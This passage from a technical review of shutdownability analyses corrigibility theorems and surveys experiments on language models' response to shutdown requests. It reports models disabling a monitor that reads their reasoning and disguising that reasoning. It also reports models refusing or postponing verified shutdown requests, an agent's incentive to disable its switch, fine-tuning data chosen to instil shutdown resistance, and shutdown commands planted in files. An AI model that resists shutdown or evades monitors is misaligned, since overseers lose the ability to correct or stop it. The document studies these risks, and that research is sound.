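Nayebi's Theorem 2 covers a single decision and allows two kinds of error. The learned total may differ from the true one by up to ε_model, and the agent may fall short of the best policy by up to ε_ctrl. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an unnecessary impact is then at most

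(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The proof follows the margin argument for reward errors. If the agent acts without approval or switches itself off with probability P, waiting instead would raise its true utility by at least PΔ₁. By Nayebi's calculation, the two kinds of error can outweigh a gain of at most ε_ctrl + 4ε_model, so P is at most (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)/Δ₁. The probabilities of lying and of causing unnecessary impacts have similar limits, and the three limits add together.

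In the example, the three fractions add up to 5/3. With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 5/3 × 0.05, or about 8%. Most of this comes from unnecessary impacts, and deference contributes only 1.7 percentage points. The bound can be tightened if ε_ctrl measures the agent's shortfall by the learned utility, which training can measure. In that case 2ε_model is enough, and the total falls to 5%.

An ε_model of 0.01 is a strict requirement, however, because the weights multiply the error in each objective. The weights add up to 21, so each objective has to be accurate to about 0.0005. If each were wrong by 0.01, the bound would be 142%, which guarantees nothing.

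Larger gaps between the weights do not solve this. With errors of 0.01 in every objective, raising the weight on deference from 8 to 80 cuts the bound on unapproved moves from 28% to 2.5%. But it raises the bound on lying from 28% to above 100%, because an error in deference now counts ten times as much and can outweigh truthfulness. Designers could avoid this by computing the deference score directly from the agent's move instead of learning it.

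Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum. In a strict lexicographic ordering, a lower objective counts only when the higher ones are exactly tied, so even a tiny error in the top objective would override everything below it. The weighted sum tolerates errors because the gaps between its weights are finite.

The paper's abstract describes the objectives as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. As with the learned rewards in fine-tuning, a low average does not rule out large errors in rare cases. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 10 in one history in a million, enough to overturn a margin of 3.

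### The same objectives over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to an agent that makes a series of decisions and discounts later ones by γ. Misbehaving now might pay off later, so each margin has to exceed everything the agent could gain in future rounds, which Nayebi bounds by

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

Only very short-sighted agents can meet this condition. The margin Δ₃ is less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the other three safety weights are all larger than α₄. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Including Δ₁ lowers the limit to 1/11, and the example weights require γ below 1/43. At γ = 1/11, a reward one step away counts for only 9% of an immediate one.

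Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3, but its calculation raises α₄ without raising the three weights that have to stay above it. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward can't help, because the limit of 1/11 already assumes that the task reward contributes almost nothing.

The restriction reflects a real incentive to avoid shutdown. The theorem does not specify the safety rewards after shutdown. Suppose they are zero, and the agent expects an order to shut down. If it waits for the order, it gets 8 for deference and 4 for truthfulness before its rewards stop. If it disables the switch, it gets −12 in that round but can then return to deferring and telling the truth, for 12 per round while it runs. Ignoring the small task reward, disabling the switch yields more discounted reward when 12γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 24, or when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9,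 the agent would give up 24 to gain 108, so the reward for deference gives it a reason to stay on. Designers could remove this incentive by continuing the safety rewards after shutdown.

Even for a short-sighted agent, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which grows very fast with the number of rounds T. With the example weights, γ = 0.02 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is about 20 for two rounds and about 1,000 for three. The bound grows this fast because an agent can behave badly in a late round and lose almost nothing from its discounted total. If the agent had to be near-optimal from every situation it could reach, as in the theorem of Gunter and colleagues, the bound would grow only in proportion to T.

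Two other parts of the theorem are also weak. The first concerns a measure of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Over T rounds, the probability that this measure ever exceeds a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For 100 rounds, that limit is at least 99.5% for every possible λ. According to the second, people benefit on balance if the errors are small enough and g, the lowest expected task utility in any safe history, is at least B. Task utility can never exceed B, so g would have to equal B exactly, and the formula then permits no error. The condition is this strict because the proof allows immediate shutdown to be worth B per round. Fixing the value of shutdown at zero would allow a useful version.

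### A bonus for accepting updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and converts it into one that accepts changes, including shutdown. The conversion has three parts:

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update people send while the agent is carrying it out and one that rejects it at no cost.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it rejected all updates. This prediction becomes the reward for both versions of the action.
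3. The accepting version earns an extra bonus δ. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it cares only about the reward for its present choice and loses nothing by being changed afterwards.

In one of Hudson's test environments, an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, with γ = 0.95 in the original goal and δ = 8. On the way it passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the tile. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 moves and the route by way of the button takes 14. The rewards are then:

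| Choice | Rejects shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly to the target | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| Press the button first | 16.4 | 24.4 |

Going directly and accepting shutdown is the best choice, but its advantage over its two main alternatives differs. It earns 8 more than going directly and rejecting shutdown, which is the full bonus δ. Errors in the prediction can't reduce this difference, because the same prediction is part of both rewards and cancels out. Only a mistake about the bonus, or a failure to learn to follow it well, can do harm. Designers can make δ as large as they like, and because the agent collects it whether or not a shutdown request arrives, a larger δ gives the agent no reason to provoke one.

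The lead over pressing the button first is only 3.7, and all of it comes from the detour to the button. The bonus δ contributes nothing because both choices accept shutdown and earn it, though after pressing the button the agent is accepting a request that can no longer arrive. The two predictions now concern different routes, so their errors need not cancel, and errors of 1.9 in opposite directions could send the agent to the button.

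If the button were on the direct route, pressing it would not hinder the agent's task, and the slightest error would determine whether the agent pressed it. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage blocking an update when doing so does not hinder the task, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel hinders it at least slightly. This may be difficult. For example, if a monitoring program uses computing power that the agent could use for its task, switching the program off would help with the task, and the converted goal would favour doing so at any value of δ.

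The design also depends on the agent learning to ignore the future. Suppose it learns a discount factor of h instead of zero, and each later step would earn it about as much as the present one. If V is the predicted value of its action, it accepts a shutdown that is certain only if h is below δ/(V + 2δ), which is 8/36, or 0.22, in the example. Raising δ raises this limit, but never to one half, because the agent would also lose all its future bonuses by shutting down. Hudson argues that neglect of the future is a reasonable default for a neural network, and that long-term goals need some training signal to appear.

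An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. It penalizes every action that creates an agent without this kind of goal, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh any benefit. Hudson assumes a known list of such actions. An action missing from the list incurs no penalty, so a single omission matters more here than the size of any error in the values.

### What Hudson's experiments found

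The first experiment used the target and the shutdown tile, plus a second tile whose shutdown signal came from an unauthorised source, with a button of its own. The agent was meant to block the unauthorised signal and accept the authorised one. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. With both signals active, the results for the authorised one were:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Pressed the button that blocks it |
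|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 89% | 3% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Ordinary reward plus 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Ordinary reward plus 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to reject shutdown | 0% | 62.5% |

The tile triggered a request only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. The agents in the last row had no way to refuse the order, and most of them learned to stop it from arriving. This can happen when designers protect only the response to the order. Hudson's own agents pressed the button in two of the 64 runs, although the detour could only leave them worse off.

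In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. Agents trained with Hudson's method accepted an update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on the amount of fruit, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting in 96% of trials, but accepted in only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that could not reject updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per trial, compared with almost eight for ordinary agents.

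The third experiment used three language models and 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told the models to cheat, and also that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average, from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. When the prompt described the converted goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases on average. The rate at which the models tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

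This last result only weakly supports the method. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that simply follows instructions would leave the monitor on. The experiment also does not test whether the models would learn the converted reward accurately, because none of them were trained on it.

### Why a lack of preference can survive errors

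Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complex human preferences. For example, manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. Thorstad, who is more optimistic, compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise not mind staying on, but prefer to shut down when asked. Such a preference would provide a margin for error that indifference lacks, but only if training instils it.

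Thornley looks for a simpler condition that would work even if an agent's goals were badly wrong. His agents have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a long run with ten paperclips to an equally long one with nine, but would have no preference between either of those and a short run with one paperclip.

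Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference can persist when one option gets slightly better. In his example, a person has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, despite preferring mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of utilities can represent this, because if pistachio equals mint and mint with chips is better than mint, then mint with chips must also be better than pistachio. A large enough improvement would settle the choice for a person, but Thornley's agents are supposed to keep choosing at random between runs of different lengths however much better one of them becomes. If they do, an error of any size in the value of long runs won't make them prefer long runs.

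This doesn't yet mean that the agent accepts shutdown. If it can delay shutdown with certainty by pressing a button, an agent that fits the description perfectly presses it half the time. Thornley's case rests on less predictable settings, where every option leaves some chance of each length. He proves that, with some further conditions, the agent then maximises

Σ u(X | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of option X if the run has length l, and the sum is over all possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

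Suppose an agent that doesn't resist shutdown gets a utility of 1 if people shut it down early and 5 if they shut it down late. Resisting lowers each utility by 0.1 and cuts the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%. An ordinary agent resists because its expected utility is 4.5 if it resists and 1.4 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent adds the two utilities without weighting them by probability. It doesn't resist, because the total is 0.9 + 4.9 = 5.8 if it resists and 1 + 5 = 6 if it doesn't.

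The margin of 0.2 comes entirely from what the agent loses by resisting. An error that overrates late shutdown adds the same amount to both sums, so it cancels however large it is. Errors that favour resisting within each length do not cancel, and an error of 0.05 in each of the four values is enough to produce a tie. Hudson's design has the same weakness, because it does not protect against ways of avoiding shutdown that lose the agent nothing. In utility indifference, the correcting term has to compare being on with being off, so errors in that comparison do not cancel.

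Some philosophers argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to fill the gaps itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Training then also has to teach the agent to do this correctly.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for producing this behaviour. The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to remember or observe which lengths it chose before. On repetition i, an item worth c earns

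λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could earn in a run of that length. Dividing by m puts long and short runs on the same scale. The power of λ lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in eight of its first ten attempts would get 0.73 times the usual reward for another long run and 1.37 times for a short one. Because it can't remember its choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose each length half the time.

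Developers may get m wrong, since it can be hard to compute. The effect of such an error on the best policy can be worked out for two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 repetitions, the settings in the later experiments:

| Pay for a short run, relative to a long one | Long runs chosen by an ordinary reward-maximiser | Long runs chosen under this reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any share | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 51% |
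| 0.5 | 100% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 61% |

Even a tenfold error moves the choice by only 11 percentage points, because the penalty for repetition counteracts it. This is the only one of the four designs in which a large error in the relative value of staying on has a small, gradual effect. But the table describes a policy that is optimal for the reward, and a trained network's policy may not be optimal.

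The first experiments used a very simple learning algorithm in a single small grid. Cullen and colleagues later trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five squares by five and tested them on 200 others. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. They scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between shorter and longer runs, and about the same for the share of available coins they collected in a run of the chosen length. A randomness score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time. Agents with an ordinary reward collected a smaller share of the coins on the new grids, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

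An online post, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes newer experiments on two 8-billion-parameter language models. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, both models chose the best short run and the best long run almost equally often on new tasks. The researchers then gave them a different kind of prompt, in which the model could pay to make a longer run more likely. Paying raised the model's expected score but lowered its score at every run length, so Thornley's agent should refuse.

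| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a kind of choice the models had not practised. But when sampling its answers, Qwen would still pay to delay shutdown in about 30% of cases, and Llama in more than 20%. In an earlier version, where a smaller model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

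The researchers also tested prompts where influencing shutdown carried no penalty. The trained Qwen model was close to indifferent, as the formula predicts. Llama still tended not to influence shutdown, even on prompts where doing so improved its score for every length. This error happens to be on the safe side, but it shows that the two models learned different rules from the same reward.

### Unlikely survival and lost performance

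Hudson objects that Thornley's agent treats a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, because the formula gives every possible length the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose that an agent has received a shutdown command and has a one in a million chance of surviving it, whatever it does. It can close down its work in an orderly way, which is worth 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it survives, or continue a long project, which is worth 0.9 if it shuts down and 5 if it survives. An ordinary agent would close down its work, since the expected utilities are about 1 and 0.9. Thornley's agent adds the two values for each option, giving 1 and 5.9, so it continues the project.

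This may do little harm if people can cut the power. It is more serious if shutdown depends on the agent's cooperation, or if the agent uses its last moments to prepare for a survival that almost certainly won't happen. The problem also makes the design sensitive to tiny changes in the environment. If the chance of survival rises from exactly zero to one in a million, the sum counts the long run at full weight.

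There seems to be no direct reply to Hudson, though the newer experiments rely on a weaker condition, that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between lengths. This condition keeps the main protection against resistance without requiring equal weights. It doesn't specify how the agent should weigh an unlikely survival when it can't change the odds.

Thorstad mainly objects that these agents give up too much performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it by three and lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each run length. They acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary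 meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would prefer longer runs.

The design cannot protect against errors without this loss. It cannot distinguish between a real thousandfold benefit from running longer and a thousandfold mistake about that benefit, so the agent ignores both.

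## Experiments on language models

An experimenter can change one thing about a language model's situation, such as a sentence in its instructions, and count how often it still accepts shutdown. The experimenter doesn't need to know the model's reward or assume that the model is near-optimal. However, the experiments below did not use the theorems' distances to measure how large their changes were.

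### Changing the instructions

In the maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72% of the time even when instructed to comply. According to Thorstad, the researchers then tried stronger wordings. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its current task reduced resistance only to 67%, but telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance to 2%.

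Thorstad adds that DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Telling the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it. If the models had been trying to survive, that explanation should have made them resist more. Thorstad also points out that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remained after the instruction to comply, and that the study tested thirteen models on a single task in which continuing did no significant harm.

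*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared two short additions to the end of a prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. The test had 76 scenarios, only some of which concerned shutdown, and an AI judge decided whether each response showed any of the unwanted behaviours.

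| Version of Qwen3-30B | Unwanted behaviour, with the encouraging addition | With the forbidding addition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training to follow instructions | 60% | 25% |
| Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| Thinking | 73% | 4% |

Hoscilowicz did not test the prompts without either addition, so the rates don't show which one had more effect. The model trained to follow instructions shifted by 79 points and the base model by 35. The training that makes a model obey an order to shut down may therefore also make it more likely to obey someone else's order not to.

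### Changing the request, its timing and the task

*ShutdownMod* tested seven models in three settings: programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Each setting had 50 tasks or conversations. The researchers inserted six differently worded shutdown requests at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and continuing to issue task commands all counted as non-compliance.

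The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Changing the wording hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, since none of them exceeded 4% under any wording in any setting. Qwen 3.8 27B was much more sensitive to wording. Each figure below comes from about 500 responses.

| Request | Qwen on SWE-bench | Qwen on Terminal-Bench | Qwen on SWE-chat |
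|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to stop | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| Emergency halt ordered by a human overseer | 0.6% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Production systems are down | 0.4% | 27.5% | 5.6% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.8% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Task cancelled | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Token budget nearly used up | 2.2% | 11.4% | 5.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with the production-incident request about eight times as often as with the plain request. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with the plain request more often than with any of the other five. A developer who tested one wording in one setting could therefore get a very misleading result. However, the settings differed in interface and scoring rules as well as in task.

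Timing also affected models differently. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9% in the last, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.0% to 8.7%. On SWE-chat, non-compliance across all seven models stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% regardless of timing.

### Removing the signature check

In a separate set of runs, *ShutdownMod* removed the signature check and any mention of a trusted operator. It reports that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi K3. But the two sets of runs used different scoring rules. A reply that neither stopped nor continued the task counted as "no decision" with the check but as non-compliance without it. The table instead gives the share of all scored replies that did not register a stop, using about 3,000 replies per model and setting with the check and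 300 without.

| Model | SWE-bench, with the check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with the check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
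| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Most models still stopped less often without the check, but Fable 5's increase on Terminal-Bench shrinks from 23 points to 17. DeepSeek's result changes more. By the researchers' count, the check made little difference to it on Terminal-Bench. By this count, it stopped far more often without the check, perhaps because it had fewer commands to choose from and format correctly. (With the check, the Terminal-Bench figures also leave out some badly formatted replies, which make up 8% of the planned tests for Kimi.)

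Wording mattered more when models could not verify the request. Without verification, Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of Terminal-Bench runs when the request mentioned the token budget, but in only 4% when it came from a human overseer. When Fable 5 could verify the request, it failed to stop in 0% of runs with either wording. On SWE-bench without verification, Kimi failed to stop in 46% of runs with the token-budget request and 0% with the human overseer's request.

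Each of these rates measured without the check comes from only about 50 replies, so smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers ran the plain request on SWE-bench twice without the check, and DeepSeek's non-compliance rate was 18% in one set of runs and 8% in the other.

Stopping is sometimes the wrong response to an unverified request. The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Training a model to stop whenever it reads an instruction to stop would improve its score on genuine requests, but would also let anyone who can edit a file it reads switch it off.

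### Changing the training

The experiments by Hudson and by Thornley's colleagues changed training in order to make agents accept shutdown. Ye and colleagues looked for training data that would have the opposite effect without appearing to. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 80 prompts about being shut down or replaced, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for resistance. Before fine-tuning, the average was below 0.06. After fine-tuning on the small data sets from their evolutionary search, the average was between 0.16 and 0.22. (Different AI judges gave the two sets of scores, but the judges agreed closely.)

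These averages include partial credit for weak or ambiguous signs of resistance, so they don't show how often the model resisted. An answer counted as resistance if it argued for staying on, tried to delay the decision or appealed to the user's guilt. The prompts tested only what the model wrote, because it had no opportunity to act.

Ye and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on 540 sets from an extended collection covering 18 target behaviours. About two-thirds of the sets produced their intended behaviour again, and 71% of those also raised resistance to shutdown, although the search had chosen most of them for other effects. To rule out the usual effect of fine-tuning, they counted a score only if it exceeded the average for 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data by more than three standard deviations.

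Resistance to shutdown may be unusually easy to produce by accident, but Ye and colleagues suggest another explanation for a similar pattern in their original collection. Before fine-tuning, the model often answered shutdown prompts with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Fine-tuning may have made it more willing to discuss the subject, which could raise its score even if it were no more inclined to resist.

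The remaining third of the sets failed to reproduce their intended behaviour when the researchers retrained on the same data. Most of these had produced only weak effects the first time. Random variation between training runs can therefore determine whether a weak side effect appears.

Narrow training can also change behaviour more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models at successive points in such training and found that they mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping earlier might avoid some of the misalignment. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. However, Ye and colleagues produced side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters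 by searching for training data that would cause them. A small model may therefore be fairly robust to most data but still vulnerable to data selected to cause side effects.

### Random changes to the parameters

Researchers can also add random numbers to a model's parameters and measure its behaviour as the numbers grow. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) did this with LLaMA2-7B-chat and tested whether it still refused harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from accepting shutdown. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the pattern as a basin, with the model safe only inside it. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one.

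At a shift of 0.25 on the paper's scale, the smaller model still wrote fluently but failed to refuse a harmful request. Its fluency broke down only beyond about 0.4. A developer who checked only whether a modified model still wrote fluently could therefore miss the loss of a safety behaviour. Such a check might also miss that a model had stopped accepting shutdown.

We would expect a basin if safety is lower semicontinuous. But we can infer little from the basin's width in a random direction about its width in the directions in which fine-tuning moves the parameters, because a model could keep a behaviour after large random shifts and still lose it after a tiny shift in a particular direction. Experiments that randomly disturb a model's representations have the same limitation.

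### Other explanations for failing to stop

Some models may have misunderstood their instructions. On SWE-chat, Qwen had an 18.2% non-compliance rate with the plain request and accounted for nearly all the non-compliance with that wording. In 46% of the non-compliant replies that an AI judge could classify, the model accepted the shutdown in words but chose the command for postponing it. Some models also treated the token-budget request as a deadline. Kimi, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

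Other models doubted that the request was genuine. This was the most common reason on Terminal-Bench, where models called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies, although few of these models used the signature check. Doubt can't explain all of the non-compliance, because on SWE-chat 61% of non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the request. The most common stated reason on SWE-chat was that the task came first, at 26%. A model's stated reason may differ from what caused its behaviour.

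Role-play is harder to rule out, especially in tests that ask a model how it feels about shutdown. A model that pleads to stay on may be imitating a fictional AI. Ye and colleagues cite one theory, called persona selection, that fine-tuning has surprising side effects because it changes which character the model plays. On this theory, resistance in conversation might not carry over to a coding task, but it could have practical consequences if the model kept playing the same character when it had tools.

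Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *ShutdownMod* used two AI judges to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Separate transcripts from real deployments averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to the judges as real use. If models complied mainly because they recognised a test, non-compliance should have been highest on SWE-chat, but it was higher on Terminal-Bench. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the settings differed in other ways and the judges' ratings don't show what the tested models recognised.

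Misunderstanding is a less worrying cause of non-compliance than a wish to survive, and clearer instructions may fix it. But an agent that misunderstands a shutdown request still keeps running. Qwen failed to comply most often when the message was about a production incident, the kind an operator might send in an emergency.

### What these results can test

A sharp change in these rates does not refute any of the stability theorems. Many guarantee only that changes below some threshold are harmless, without giving the threshold. If a model's behaviour changes greatly after someone adds a sentence, that addition may have been above the threshold. A finite number of trials also cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a very steep slope.

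Changes that look small can be very large as the theorems measure them. Suppose a controller used to ignore a model's request to check a signature and now replies that the signature is valid. This one difference adds 2 to the measured change in the environment in the bound for fixed policies. The bound then allows a loss of safety greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Similarly, Ye and colleagues used only 150 training examples, but they made about 76 updates to the model without limiting how far it could drift.

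The experiments can, however, show the minimum size of a change. On Terminal-Bench, the share of Fable 5's replies that registered a stop fell by 17 percentage points without the signature check. If a reply took 200 tokens on average, the side-by-side argument for fixed policies implies that the limit on the chance of the two runs separating was at least 0.00085 per token, or about 1 in 1,200. So a change that looks negligible at each token could account for the whole drop.

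By a similar calculation for training, the KL bound implies that raising the probability of resistance from 6% to 20% requires a divergence of at least 0.11 nats per answer. Ye and colleagues did not report the divergence their fine-tuning produced, so it could have been close to this minimum or much larger.

A more informative experiment would vary the size of the change. Researchers could save a model at many points during fine-tuning, then measure each saved version's divergence from the original and run the same shutdown tests on it. The results would show how far the model can diverge before its behaviour changes, and could show whether resistance to shutdown rises gradually or within a narrow range of divergence.

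The experiments also test something different from what the theorems cover. The theorem for fixed policies is about the probability that an agent ever shuts down, whereas *ShutdownMod* records its response to a single request. An agent that delayed shutdown by ten minutes would fail the test but count as safe under the theorem. Neither *ShutdownMod* nor Ye and colleagues' prompts would detect an agent that had persuaded its operators never to request shutdown.

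Tests can also miss rare failures. Grok 4.6 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 tests on SWE-bench. If the tests were independent, its true failure rate would be below 0.1%. But they covered only 50 tasks, and if failures depended mainly on the task, the result would rule out only rates above about 6%. Even a rate of 0.1% would leave much less protection against further training than the one-in-a-million rate in the earlier examples. A drift of 0.37 nats could raise the probability of resistance from 0.1% to 10%, while reaching 10% from one in a million would take 1.06 nats.
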